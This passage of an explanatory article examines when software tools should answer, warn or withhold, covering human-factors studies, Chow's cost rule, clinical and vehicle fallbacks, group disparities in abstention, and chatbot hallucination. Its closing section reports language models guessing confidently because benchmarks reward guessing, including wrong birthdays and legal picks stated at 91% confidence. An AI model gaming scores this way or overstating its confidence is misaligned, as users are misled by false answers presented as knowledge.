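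Liu and colleagues did not test a warning that a case was unfamiliar. Their participants were also members of the public, not judges, and a radiologist reading an infant's scan has much more relevant knowledge. A developer should therefore measure how well the intended users do on the flagged cases without the tool before choosing to withhold its answers.

### Telling users how familiar an input looks

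*Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (Park, Awadalla and colleagues, 2021) tested a confidence score instead of a warning. The score converted the output of an out-of-distribution detector to a scale from 0 to 100, set so that about 95% of suitable inputs would score 90 or more. In an online survey, 192 people looked at 24 hypothetical results from consumer health tools that analysed skin photographs, lung sounds or movement. Half of the results came with a score. Participants rated how much they trusted each result and whether they would make a medical decision based on it.

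The score had a moderate effect on trust (an effect size of 0.39, where about 0.1 counts as small and 0.3 as medium) and a smaller effect on willingness to act (0.18). The effects were largest for photographs and smallest for movement data, which participants saw as a graph. People may find a score easier to use when they can see what is wrong with the input.

High scores increased trust more than low scores reduced it (0.48 against 0.32). This is worrying because the detectors often gave high scores to inputs that the tools handled badly. The skin classifier's accuracy fell from 92% to 74% on photographs from a different collection, yet the two detectors behind the score flagged only 10% and 26% of those photographs. The rest would have scored 90 or more, giving users misleading reassurance. The detectors did much better on irrelevant pictures, such as photographs of faces, and flagged at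 least 95% of them.

The survey can't show how people would respond to such a misleading score, because Park and colleagues always paired low scores with unsuitable inputs and high scores with suitable ones. The participants also knew that the data were not their own and that their decisions had no consequences.

### Trust in the remaining answers

Withholding some answers may also change how people treat the answers they still get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* by Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), 455 online participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. After each decision, they saw a message from the AI and could change their choice. They never learned whether their choices were good.

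The researchers randomly assigned participants to an AI that advised on every decision or to one that skipped two with the message "No advice available." The second group had read beforehand that the AI would give advice when its input was judged beneficial, but the researchers chose the two skipped decisions at random. On the last two decisions, both AIs recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen.

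| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (the top 30% or so) | 38.2% accepted the advice | 53.3% accepted the advice |
| Everyone else | 73.4% accepted the advice | 68.1% accepted the advice |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between experts and non-experts, but the drop among non-experts was not significant by itself. How expert people felt predicted their response to abstention, but the accuracy of their first choices did not.

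Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts from becoming less willing to take the AI's advice. When their first choice was poor, those whose AI always gave advice accepted it 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later. Those whose AI sometimes abstained accepted its advice 60.6% of the time before it first abstained and 67.2% afterwards. These figures come from only 182 decisions. The researchers attribute the effect to mental effort, which self-rated experts said was lower when the AI sometimes abstained. But they estimate that this explains only about 2 percentage points of the increase, which leaves most of it unexplained.

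The experiment didn't test whether withholding bad advice improves decisions, since all of the AI's advice was sound. With a less reliable tool, accepting more advice could lead to more mistakes. Wolczynski and colleagues also didn't compare explanations for the missing advice, or separate the effect of the instructions from that of the skipped decisions. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and the "experts" were people who rated their own financial skills highly, so the results may not apply to a doctor who uses the same tool for years.

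### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue has long been a problem in clinical software. People pay less attention to warnings when they see many of them, especially unhelpful ones. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a 2017 study of clinical decision support which found that clinicians accepted fewer recommendations when they received many. They also cite field research on radiologists who used AI for diagnosis. In two of three departments, the radiologists stopped using the AI's results because they found it too demanding to reconcile them with their own judgement. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts, as described earlier, after complaints about their number.

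Hospitals often track the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss. A high rate is a warning sign, but it is hard to interpret without knowing which alerts were right. Suppose a check flags 100 scans, and the tool has read 90 of them correctly. A doctor who dismisses 90 warnings may have judged every case correctly, or may have dismissed them without reading, including the warnings on all ten misread scans. To tell which, the hospital has to check what the doctor did with those ten scans.

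Extra false alarms may make users pay less attention to all warnings, including the correct ones. This alert fatigue limits how cautious a check can usefully be.

### Warnings for people who analyse data

A data analyst who is warned about a dataset can often repair the data, not just accept or reject an answer. In *JupyterLab in Retrograde* (2024), Harrison, Bryson and colleagues describe an add-on for JupyterLab, a program in which data scientists write and run code step by step. The add-on follows the code and posts notifications about possible unfairness at the side of the screen, without blocking the user's work. It flags, for instance, data that include race or gender, values that are missing more often for one group, or a model that performs worse for some groups.

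The researchers asked 51 data scientists to build a model that would approve or reject loans without human oversight. They planted several problems in the data. For example, income was often missing for women whose loans had been approved, so deleting all incomplete records would remove many of these women and make the dataset less representative. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see notifications throughout the task, only near the end, or never.

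| Participants who... (out of 17 per group) | Notified throughout | Notified near the end | Never notified |
|---|---|---|---|
| used race or gender to predict approval | 5 | 11 | 12 |
| deleted all incomplete records | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| estimated missing values instead | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| used postcodes, which can stand in for race | 8 | 11 | 9 |

Early notifications seem to have changed how people used race and gender. People who got notifications near the end could still change their models, but most did not. One explained that the notifications "only popped up at the end". None of the 34 people without early notifications checked whether the missing values followed a pattern by race or gender, so a warning gave them information they were unlikely to look for themselves.

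Harrison and colleagues ran no significance tests because the groups were so small. In a standard exact test on their counts, a difference as large as 5 against 12 would arise by chance about 4% of the time, and one as large as 5 against 11 about 8%. The differences in the other rows are much smaller and could easily be due to chance. The better-supported result also involved the simplest remedy, since leaving out a column takes one line of code.

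Even a clear warning didn't always change the outcome. One participant who was warned about race and gender throughout the task kept both in the model because they made it more accurate. Another understood that values were missing more often for women but wrote, "Sometimes I didn't know what action to take".

### Standing disclaimers and triggered warnings

A standing disclaimer appears with every answer, such as "Not tested on children" under each X-ray score. A triggered warning could use the same words but appears only when the software detects a child. A doctor who has correctly ignored the standing disclaimer on 500 adults still has to notice that it matters when the next patient is a child. With a triggered warning, the software identifies that patient for the doctor, provided that the check works.

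None of these experiments compared the two directly, but some results suggest that general statements have little effect. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians apparently misread a deferral minutes after confirming what it meant. In the finance experiment, self-rated experts who had read that their AI would be selective behaved much like the comparison group until the AI first skipped a decision. In Kim and colleagues' study, described earlier, extra background on an AI tool did not measurably change physicians' treatment decisions.

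Disclaimers are still needed for limits the software cannot detect. Triggered warnings also carry a risk, because users may take the absence of a warning as approval. In the survey by Park and colleagues, high scores affected trust more than low ones, which suggests that this risk is real. A short standing note on what the check examines, such as "checks age and image quality only", might reduce the risk, but these studies did not test one.

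### What makes a warning usable

For the two-year-old's scan, a usable warning might read: "Patient is 2. This tool is untested under 19 and often misreads infants. No score shown. Please read the scan yourself or call a radiologist." The warning includes a reason and instructions, and it appears before the doctor has seen a score. If the tool is used mainly on adults, such warnings will also be rare. The experiments support some of these features much more strongly than others.

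| Feature | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Comes before the answer | People did better with a deferral message alone than with the message and the prediction (Bondi and colleagues). Early notifications changed more models than late ones (Harrison and colleagues). | Some experimental support |
| Is rare | Self-rated experts accepted more advice when the AI sometimes gave none (Wolczynski and colleagues). Field research on alert fatigue points the same way. | Indirect support |
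| States an action | Some data scientists followed a suggested remedy, while others didn't know what to do (Harrison and colleagues). | Participants' comments only |
| States a reason | None of the experiments compared the same warning with and without a reason. | Untested |

Even the evidence on timing is incomplete, because none of these studies tested showing the warning first and the prediction only after the user has made a judgement. Bondi and colleagues hid the prediction completely. Delaying it instead might preserve useful answers and reduce automation bias, but add time to each flagged case.

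Reasons are worth including in a warning, despite the lack of direct evidence, because they let users recognise a false alarm. If the warning shows that a 52-year-old's age was entered as 2, the doctor can correct it, whereas "unusual input" would not show what was wrong. Telling users what to do could also address the problem that Jabbour and colleagues found. Instead of "the model defers to you", the software could display "pneumonia not assessed: this is not a negative result, please assess it yourself". Developers could test such wording fairly cheaply by randomly varying the message on the same flagged cases and counting both missed and unneeded treatments.

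## When should a tool answer, warn or withhold?

When a check flags an input, the tool can show its answer as usual, show it with a warning, or withhold it. The best choice depends partly on how often the flags are right, which in turn depends on how common unsuitable inputs are.

Suppose a hospital runs the X-ray classifier on 10,000 scans a year, and 300 of them are out of scope because the patients are infants. A check that catches 80% of out-of-scope scans and wrongly flags 5% of suitable ones would flag 240 of the infants' scans and 485 of the 9,700 suitable scans, so only 240 of its 725 flags (33%) would be correct. At a hospital where only 30 of 10,000 scans are of infants, the same check would give about 21 false alarms for every correct flag.

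| Out-of-scope scans per 10,000 | False alarm rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5% | 240 | 485 | 33% |
| 300 | 1% | 240 | 97 | 71% |
| 30 | 5% | 24 | 499 | 5% |
| 30 | 1% | 24 | 100 | 19% |

The rows with a 1% false alarm rate are optimistic, because a threshold that produces fewer false alarms usually also catches fewer unsuitable scans. An age rule avoids most of this problem, since it raises a false alarm only when someone enters the wrong age.

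The classifier can still be right about a scan that was correctly flagged. If it misreads 25% of infants' scans and 3% of the others, much as in Shin and colleagues' test, it misreads about 75 of the 725 flagged scans (60 of infants and about 15 others), or roughly 10%. In the hospital with few infants, it misreads 4% of the flagged scans.

The check would also miss most of the classifier's mistakes. Over the year, the classifier would misread about 366 scans in the first hospital, and 291 of these would be ordinary scans with nothing in particular to trigger the check.

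### Comparing the cost of an error with the cost of withholding

Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *E* the cost of an error and *W* the cost of withholding an answer. Showing the answer costs *pE* on average. Withholding it costs *W*, whether or not the answer was right. Withholding is therefore cheaper when

p > W/E.

Chow's rule is named after C. K. Chow, who studied automatic character recognition in the 1950s. Under this rule, if a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a withheld one, the tool should withhold any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. In that case, it should withhold an infant's score (25%) and show an older child's (3%).

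*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) considers a case where withholding an answer is a fifth as bad as an error. The X-ray classifier would report pneumonia if the probability of pneumonia is above 80%, report a normal chest if it is below 20%, and withhold the answer in between. The classifier doesn't need an exact probability, because it would report pneumonia at both 88% and 96%.

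Different errors rarely do equal harm. Suppose we score the harm of a missed pneumonia at 100, a false report of pneumonia at 10 and a withheld answer at 5. Reporting a normal chest then does the least expected harm only if the probability of pneumonia is below 5%, and reporting pneumonia only if it is above 50%. The tool should withhold its answer between those thresholds, so it needs much stronger evidence to report a normal chest than to report pneumonia.

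The expected loss from withholding, *W*, includes mistakes by the person who takes over. If that person is wrong with probability *q*, an error causes a loss *E*, and the person's time costs *T*, then *W* = *qE* + *T*. This is lower than the expected loss from answering only when the tool's error probability, *p*, is greater than *q* + *T/E*. In Liu and colleagues' experiment on release terms, unaided people's error rate on unfamiliar defendants was only 0.9 percentage points below the model's. At those rates, withholding would be better only if a person's time cost less than 0.9% of the loss from an error.

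The harm from withholding a score can also vary from case to case, which the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows. Withholding a score does less harm at noon, when a radiologist is in the building, than at three in the morning. A tool with access to the staff rota could use a different threshold at night.

Finding *p* is harder than applying the rule. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice, and that the error costs are also usually unknown. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites evidence that the rule performs poorly when the probabilities are badly off. Such large errors are most likely for unfamiliar inputs.

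For a flagged input, a developer should therefore take *p* from tests on similar cases rather than from the tool's own confidence. Small tests leave a lot of doubt, because even if the classifier reads 30 infants' scans without a mistake, its true error rate could still be almost 10%. With a threshold of 10%, about 30 scans without a mistake is the smallest test that would justify showing the score.

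### When a warning is the best option

A warning leaves the decision to the user, so its value depends on when users heed it. Here, heeding a warning means setting the answer aside and proceeding as if the tool had withheld it. Let *a* be the share of wrong answers for which users heed the warning, *b* the share of right answers for which they do, and *C* the cost of the interruption. The average cost of a warning is

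p[aW + (1 − a)E] + (1 − p)bW + C.

If users heed the warning equally often for right and wrong answers, *a* and *b* both equal some rate *h*, and the formula shortens to

hW + (1 − h)pE + C.

This is a weighted average of the loss from withholding (*W*) and the loss from answering (*pE*), plus the loss from the interruption. An average can't be lower than the smaller of the two values, so such a warning is never the best option. A warning helps only if users heed it more often when the answer is wrong.

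Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 100, withholding a loss of 10 and showing a warning a loss of 0.5. If 10% of answers are wrong, answering and withholding both have an expected loss of 10. If a warning leads users to discard 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, its expected loss is 0.1 × (8 + 20) + 0.9 × 2 + 0.5, or 5.1. If they discard half of each, the expected loss is 10.5.

| Heeded when the answer is wrong / right | Average cost at p = 10% | A warning is the cheapest option when p is |
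|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 5.1 | between about 3% and 29% |
| 60% / 40% | 8.7 | between about 8% and 13% |
| 50% / 50% | 10.5 | never in this range |

In the hospital with few infants, about 4% of flagged answers would be wrong. A warning would barely be worthwhile at the best of these heeding rates, and at 60% and 40% it would lead to a greater loss than saying nothing. For a confirmed infant, with an error rate of 25%, withholding the answer leads to a loss of 10. A warning leads to a loss of 9 if doctors heed it at the best rates, but 15 at 60% and 40%.

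A developer therefore needs to know whether users can tell good answers from bad ones. A radiologist who can see that the software has marked a normal thymus can probably tell that its answer is wrong. The Serengeti participants mostly couldn't spot the AI's errors, because they struggled with the same photographs. The formula also overstates the benefit of warnings, since it assumes that people who disregard a score decide as well as if they had never seen it.

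Hospitals can estimate both heeding rates by reviewing a sample of flagged cases once the correct diagnosis is known.

### Trading coverage for accuracy

Researchers call the share of inputs that a tool answers its coverage. Lower coverage usually means fewer errors among the answers shown, but each further reduction tends to help less. Suppose a weaker classifier would misread 300 of its 1,000 most doubtful scans, 120 of the next 1,000, 80 of the 1,000 after that, and 140 of the remaining 7,000. With the same costs of 100 and 10:

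| Answers withheld | Coverage | Errors shown | Error rate of shown answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 640 | 6.4% | 64,000 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 340 | 3.8% | 44,000 |
| 2,000 | 80% | 220 | 2.8% | 42,000 |
| 3,000 | 70% | 140 | 2.0% | 44,000 |

Withholding 2,000 answers gives the lowest total loss. The next 1,000 have an error rate of 8%, below the 10% threshold, so withholding them too would increase the loss. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes Chow's general result from 1970, that the slope of the trade-off between errors and refusals equals the threshold. At a threshold of 10%, withholding another 100 borderline answers prevents about 10 errors.

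Many organisations can't quantify the harm an error would do, but they can set a target coverage, a minimum share of cases the tool must answer, and have it withhold its least reliable answers within that limit. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) prefers this approach for a tool that ranks pairs of items, because the right penalty for each abstention is hard to specify. The approach also suits a hospital that knows its radiologists can read 20 extra scans a day.

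But a target coverage doesn't show whether those 20 refusals are worthwhile, and the threshold that produces it can go out of date. If a new scanner makes most images look unfamiliar, the software may refuse hundreds of scans a day. Each refusal then causes a longer delay, because the refused scan joins a longer queue.

### Refused images in Thai eye clinics

In Google's trial of an eye-screening tool in Thailand, withholding results caused more problems than the tool's designers expected. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take up to ten weeks. The AI tool could give a result in under ten minutes and was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory.

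Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses who used the tool at 11 clinics. The developers had designed it to reject poor-quality images, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The tool rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*.

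Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid time off. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they saw no sign of disease in a rejected image, and some lost time retaking or editing images. Slow internet connections added to the delay. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload.

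For these patients, the fallback was more burdensome than the old system, which sent the picture elsewhere and let the patient stay at home. On the scale used above, suppose that a specialist's reading of the picture is a burden of 5 and a trip to another clinic is a burden of 30. The tool should withhold answers with more than a 5% chance of error if the picture goes to the specialist, but only those above 30% if the patient has to travel. A quality threshold that suits a well-staffed hospital can therefore be far too strict for a rural clinic, even if the tool makes the same errors in both.

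Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team responded by having eye specialists review ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records, instead of referring those patients automatically. This spared some patients an unnecessary journey. Google also held workshops in which nurses and specialists designed new ways of working with the tool.

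*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The tool detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while the specialists who re-read every image as a safeguard detected 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients. Altogether, 31.5% of patients got a referral for disease, poor eyesight or an ungradable image. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* puts the share of rejected images in this trial at 8% to 39%.

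So the tool performed well on the images it accepted, and most of the problems came from those it refused. Google kept using the model. In March 2026, *Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026) reported over one million screenings in India, Thailand and Australia.

England's screening programme already has human graders, so they can check a doubtful image without the patient having to travel. Even there, a more cautious tool leaves graders with more work. Retinal Physician describes a test of eight commercial tools on about 200,000 English screening visits, in which the tools wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people with no visible disease. If people graded only the flagged cases, the best tool would remove 77% of visits from their queue and the worst 26%.

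### Cars at the edge of their operating domain

Developers of automated vehicles define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as dry motorways below a certain speed. The car can check this documented limitation itself, since a map shows the type of road and sensors can detect rain. SAE International's standard J3016 sets out who acts when the car is about to leave the domain. At level 3, the car alerts the driver to take over, while at level 4 it must reach a minimal risk condition by itself, such as by stopping on the hard shoulder.

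The risk of this fallback depends heavily on where the car is. Stopping on a hard shoulder may be fairly safe, while stopping in a tunnel may be more dangerous than driving on slowly through rain that the developer never tested. Chow's rule still applies, but *W* varies with the car's location.

The fallback also relies on software that may have classified the situation wrongly. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit her and stopped, but its software misidentified the crash as a side impact. The taxi then started to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is usually a cautious response, but here it made her injuries worse.

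A tool should also warn or refuse early enough for people to respond. A driver who has been watching a film needs several seconds to understand the traffic, so the car must alert them to take over well before it reaches its limit. Where possible, the car should detect the problem before the journey starts, when refusing to drive causes little more than inconvenience. The X-ray tool could also check the patient's age when the doctor orders the scan, which leaves time to find a radiologist.

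### When no safe fallback exists

Sometimes nobody competent can take over. Suppose the only doctor on duty at night in a small hospital would misread 30% of infants' scans without help, and the classifier misreads 25%. On the scale above, the loss would be at least 30 if the tool withheld the score and 25 if it showed it. Although the classifier is unreliable on infants, relying on this doctor's unaided judgement would be slightly worse.

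The tool could give a less specific answer, such as "possible abnormality, cause unclear", if tests show that it remains reliable at that level of detail. It could also delay the score until the doctor has recorded a judgement, though, as mentioned earlier, this option is untested.

Paying for a fallback is often a better solution, because changing the message on the screen won't solve the problem if neither the tool nor the available staff can do the job acceptably. The hospital could arrange for a radiologist elsewhere to read infants' scans overnight, and the developer could make this a condition of sale.

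### Which groups lose accuracy or lose answers

Averages can hide large differences between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, trained models on five datasets of images and text and had them withhold their least confident answers. Average accuracy rose on all five, but accuracy for the groups where it had been lowest rose much less or fell.

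On one dataset, the model judged whether one sentence follows from another. When it answered only half the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. In a test of predicting hair colour from photographs of faces, accuracy for the worst group fell as the model withheld more answers.

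This happens because withholding removes low-confidence answers, while a model that has learned a misleading shortcut makes mistakes with high confidence. Jones and colleagues give the example of fluid around the lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may still need a diagnosis and treatment.

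Suppose such a model gives the right answer for 40 out of 100 of these patients and tends to be less confident when it is right. If the tool withholds 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones, 20 of the remaining 70 are right, so accuracy falls from 40% to 29%. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric confidence distributions, withholding more answers steadily raises a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts above 50% and steadily lowers it if it starts below 50%.

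A training method that minimises the error of the worst-performing group worked better. It made accuracy more equal across groups before the models withheld any answers, and withholding then improved the worst group's accuracy on every dataset, though small gaps between groups remained for the chest X-rays. The method requires developers to know which group each training example belongs to.

A group can also get fewer answers. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, measured this with three models that match images to text descriptions. They set one confidence threshold so that each model would answer about 80% of images overall. On pictures of birds, the share answered in the least-answered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the average. The groups were combinations of bird type and background, such as waterbirds on land, so this is evidence about the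 mechanism and not about groups of people.

Sahoo and colleagues then measured confidence by the highest raw score alone, instead of the usual difference between the two highest raw scores. The coverage gap shrank to between 4 and 6 points, but overall error among the shown answers rose by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On a second dataset, the new score reduced the coverage gap less or not at all and raised error in the worst group by 5 to 7 points. For one model on that dataset, it did no better than adding random noise to the usual score. A fix that works on one dataset may therefore do harm on another, and developers need to measure both coverage and error for each group.

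*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that confidence-based abstention affects small groups most, because a model has less evidence about them. It proposes relying on the larger groups they belong to, and abstaining only when the evidence rules out every consistent prediction. This would give small groups more answers, but it could also repeat the adult classifier's mistake with infants if a small group differs from the larger ones.

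A tool can withhold predictions without large gaps between groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict how pupils will answer questions, with each model withholding about 20% of its predictions. The rate was between 19% and 22% for every gender category, but rose with age, from 15–18% in Years 5–8 to 22–29% in Years 9–11. The paper attributes this rise to differences in difficulty rather than unfairness, but suggests a separate threshold for each year group if a school wants equal rates.

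### Two routes to a decision

If a tool withholds answers more often for some groups, people in those groups are more likely to go through a different procedure. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank whose model is less certain about applicants from groups with little lending history. If the tool withholds uncertain predictions, more of these applicants go to manual review. There they wait longer than equally creditworthy people whom the model assesses, and the result depends more on which loan officer they get.

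Sargeant and colleagues compare this with showing every prediction and adding a yellow flag to the uncertain ones. They consider the flag easier to defend under British discrimination law, because everyone stays in the same process and the loan officer keeps the information. They are much less sure that it improves decisions. A biased officer could use the flag to justify refusing an applicant whom the model had rated as low risk with some doubt. They cite research in which most human overrides either were no better than random or favoured already advantaged groups.

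The heeding rates in the earlier formula may differ between groups. If officers heed warnings about good predictions more often for minority applicants, the same warning harms those applicants more. A bank should therefore compare its officers' overrides by group, including which applicants later repaid their loans. This comparison will be incomplete because the bank can't observe whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

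### Selective deployment

A developer can also exclude a whole group in advance, which Robert Vandersluis and Julian Savulescu call selective deployment and defend in a 2024 paper in *Bioethics*. Goetz and colleagues, who include Vandersluis, summarise the argument using the example of a tool that predicts the course of breast cancer. About 100 women get the disease for every man, and the developers trained the tool only on women.

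The hospital can wait until the tool works equally well for men, which denies women a benefit they could have now. It can use the tool on everyone, which exposes men to unreliable predictions. Or it can use the tool only on women and leave men's care to doctors. Vandersluis and Savulescu favour the last option because it improves women's care without making men's worse. They call withholding the tool from women purely for the sake of equality "levelling down", which makes some people worse off and helps nobody.

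The argument is persuasive for this example, but only if men's care stays the same. If the hospital cuts the time doctors spend on cases without AI, or if specialists lose practice, men will be worse off than before. This is why Goetz and colleagues accept deferral only on the conditions described earlier.

They also warn about exclusions based on social categories. Men's breast cancer differs biologically from women's, which gives some reason to expect errors. But if a group is missing from the data because it has had poor access to healthcare, excluding it from the tool disadvantages it again. A broad category may also be the wrong boundary, as with the X-ray vendor's age limit of 19.

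Another objection is that a temporary exclusion may become permanent. Once the developer earns money from the majority, it has less reason to collect data on everyone else. A hospital could reduce this risk by running the tool on excluded patients, with their consent and without showing the results to their doctors. Comparing those results with later diagnoses would show whether the exclusion is still justified. The developer could also set a date by which it must either extend the tool to the excluded group or publish its reasons for not doing so.

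### Abuse of refusals

Some people can exploit a tool's refusal to answer. A fraudster might submit a blurred identity document to trigger a manual review that is more lenient than the software. An attacker could flood a service with strange inputs until its reviewers can't keep up, making legitimate users wait longer. Developers can limit such abuse by capping repeated attempts and ensuring that the fallback is no easier to fool than the tool.

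An institution can also misuse refusals. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns of "strategic abstention", in which an organisation cites uncertainty to put off decisions about people it would rather not serve. A lender could set the confidence threshold so high for applicants from one district that they all go to a slow manual review, and then blame the model's uncertainty. Many applicants would give up without being formally rejected.

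An outsider who sees only one refusal can't distinguish this from honest caution. An auditor with access to the logs can check whether the lender applied the same threshold to everyone, and whether the model was less accurate for the people whose applications it deferred. The auditor can also compare how long each group waited and how many of its applicants eventually got a loan.

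## How does the choice change for chatbots and other general-purpose models?

The checks described so far compare an input with a tool's data or with its intended use. Neither comparison works well for a chatbot built on a large language model, a network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers disclose little about that text, so a hospital can't compare its own questions with it. Chatbots also have no equivalent of the X-ray software's age limit, because people use the same model to draft letters, fix code and ask about a rash.

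Even the developer, who has the training text, would learn little from the comparison. A request for a limerick about lung nodules may resemble nothing in the text, yet the model can handle it well. A question about someone's birthday has a very common form, but the model can't answer it reliably if the date was missing from the text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. However, they also list unfamiliar prompts among the causes of such errors, alongside rare facts, mistakes in the training text and tasks models handle poorly, such as counting letters.

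The practical question is therefore whether software can detect an unreliable answer, even when the question looks ordinary. Sometimes an answer is unreliable because the question leaves out a detail. In Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues' *AbstentionBench* (2025), a dog owner has a prescription for 5 mg/kg of prednisone and asks how much to give. The drug is well known, but the dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned. A good chatbot would ask for the weight. *AbstentionBench* counts this as abstention, along with "I don't know" and any other reply that avoids a definitive answer.

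### Signs that an answer may be wrong

The sign that takes the least computation is the probability of the answer's tokens. A language model already computes a probability for each token as it writes, so the only extra step is to multiply them to get the probability of the whole answer. But this is the probability of a particular wording. A model may give the date 15 June a high probability overall but divide it between "15 June", "June 15" and "the fifteenth of June", so that each version looks doubtful. Some providers also don't show customers these probabilities.

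Software can instead ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree in meaning. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that incompatible answers to one factual question suggest the model lacks the knowledge to support any of them. Each extra answer takes about as much computation as the first, and the method misses errors that the model repeats. Kalai and colleagues asked one model ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It said 2 or 3 every time, though there is only one. If it were equally likely to give either number, two answers would agree half the time despite being wrong.

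In a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the same team tried a simple version on 4,326 factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and the software withheld the answer if they weren't. The check reduced errors for all four models, but it also withheld some correct answers and took three model calls per question instead of one.

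Asking a model to state its confidence adds only a few tokens. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports a pilot test of GPT-6 Luna on 1,000 legal questions that asked it to pick the holding (a court's ruling on a point of law) that fitted a case. When none of the options was correct and the model could abstain, it still picked one 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 91%. Withholding every answer with a stated confidence below 90% greatly reduced wrong picks, to about the level achieved with a separate decision model. But a developer needs questions with known answers to find such a threshold.

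Another option is a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity and predicts whether the answer will be wrong. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) examined reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their internal activity indicated whether a problem was solvable, even when they went on to answer an unsolvable one. A probe takes little compute to run but requires access to the network, which customers of a commercial chatbot usually don't have. Like any classifier, it can also fail on questions unlike those it was trained on.

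Finally, developers can train the model itself to abstain. This requires no extra computation per question and no separate threshold, but later training can undo it. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Training on sample answers and then on people's preferences made the models abstain more often on most kinds of unanswerable question, though not on those with missing context. The last stage, which rewarded answers that software could verify as correct, made them abstain less.

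### Why training encourages guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that a model will unavoidably make up some facts when it first learns from text. A model can learn grammar from many examples, but it can't predict a person's birthday from their name. Under simplified assumptions, they prove that the error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if every date in the text is correct.

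Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage it. On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while an abstention earns none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

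OpenAI's figures for two of its models show the effect. They come from GPT-5's system card, a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about the 2025 paper, reports how often each model abstained or erred on a test of obscure facts. The last two columns are calculated from those rates.

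| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score without a penalty | Score with −1 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |

o4-mini scores slightly better on accuracy alone, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers, so it scores far worse if wrong answers carry even a mild penalty.

Kalai and colleagues propose writing the penalty into the question. The model would read that it should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the chance of being right is *c*, answering is worth

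c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if *c* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.9, an error costs 9 points. This is Chow's rule from the previous section, with a threshold of 10%.

In the 2026 paper, the four models abstained more when the penalty stated in the question was higher, but not enough. With penalties of 3 or 9 points per error, all four had negative scores, so a model that refused every question would have scored higher.

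It is easier to show that models have an incentive to guess than to establish how much of the problem that incentive causes. The Tülu results fit this explanation, since abstention fell at the stage that rewarded only correct answers, but they don't show that public leaderboards drive how companies train their models. Companies can also add their own penalties for errors, and the difference between the two OpenAI models suggests that a developer can greatly change how often a model abstains.

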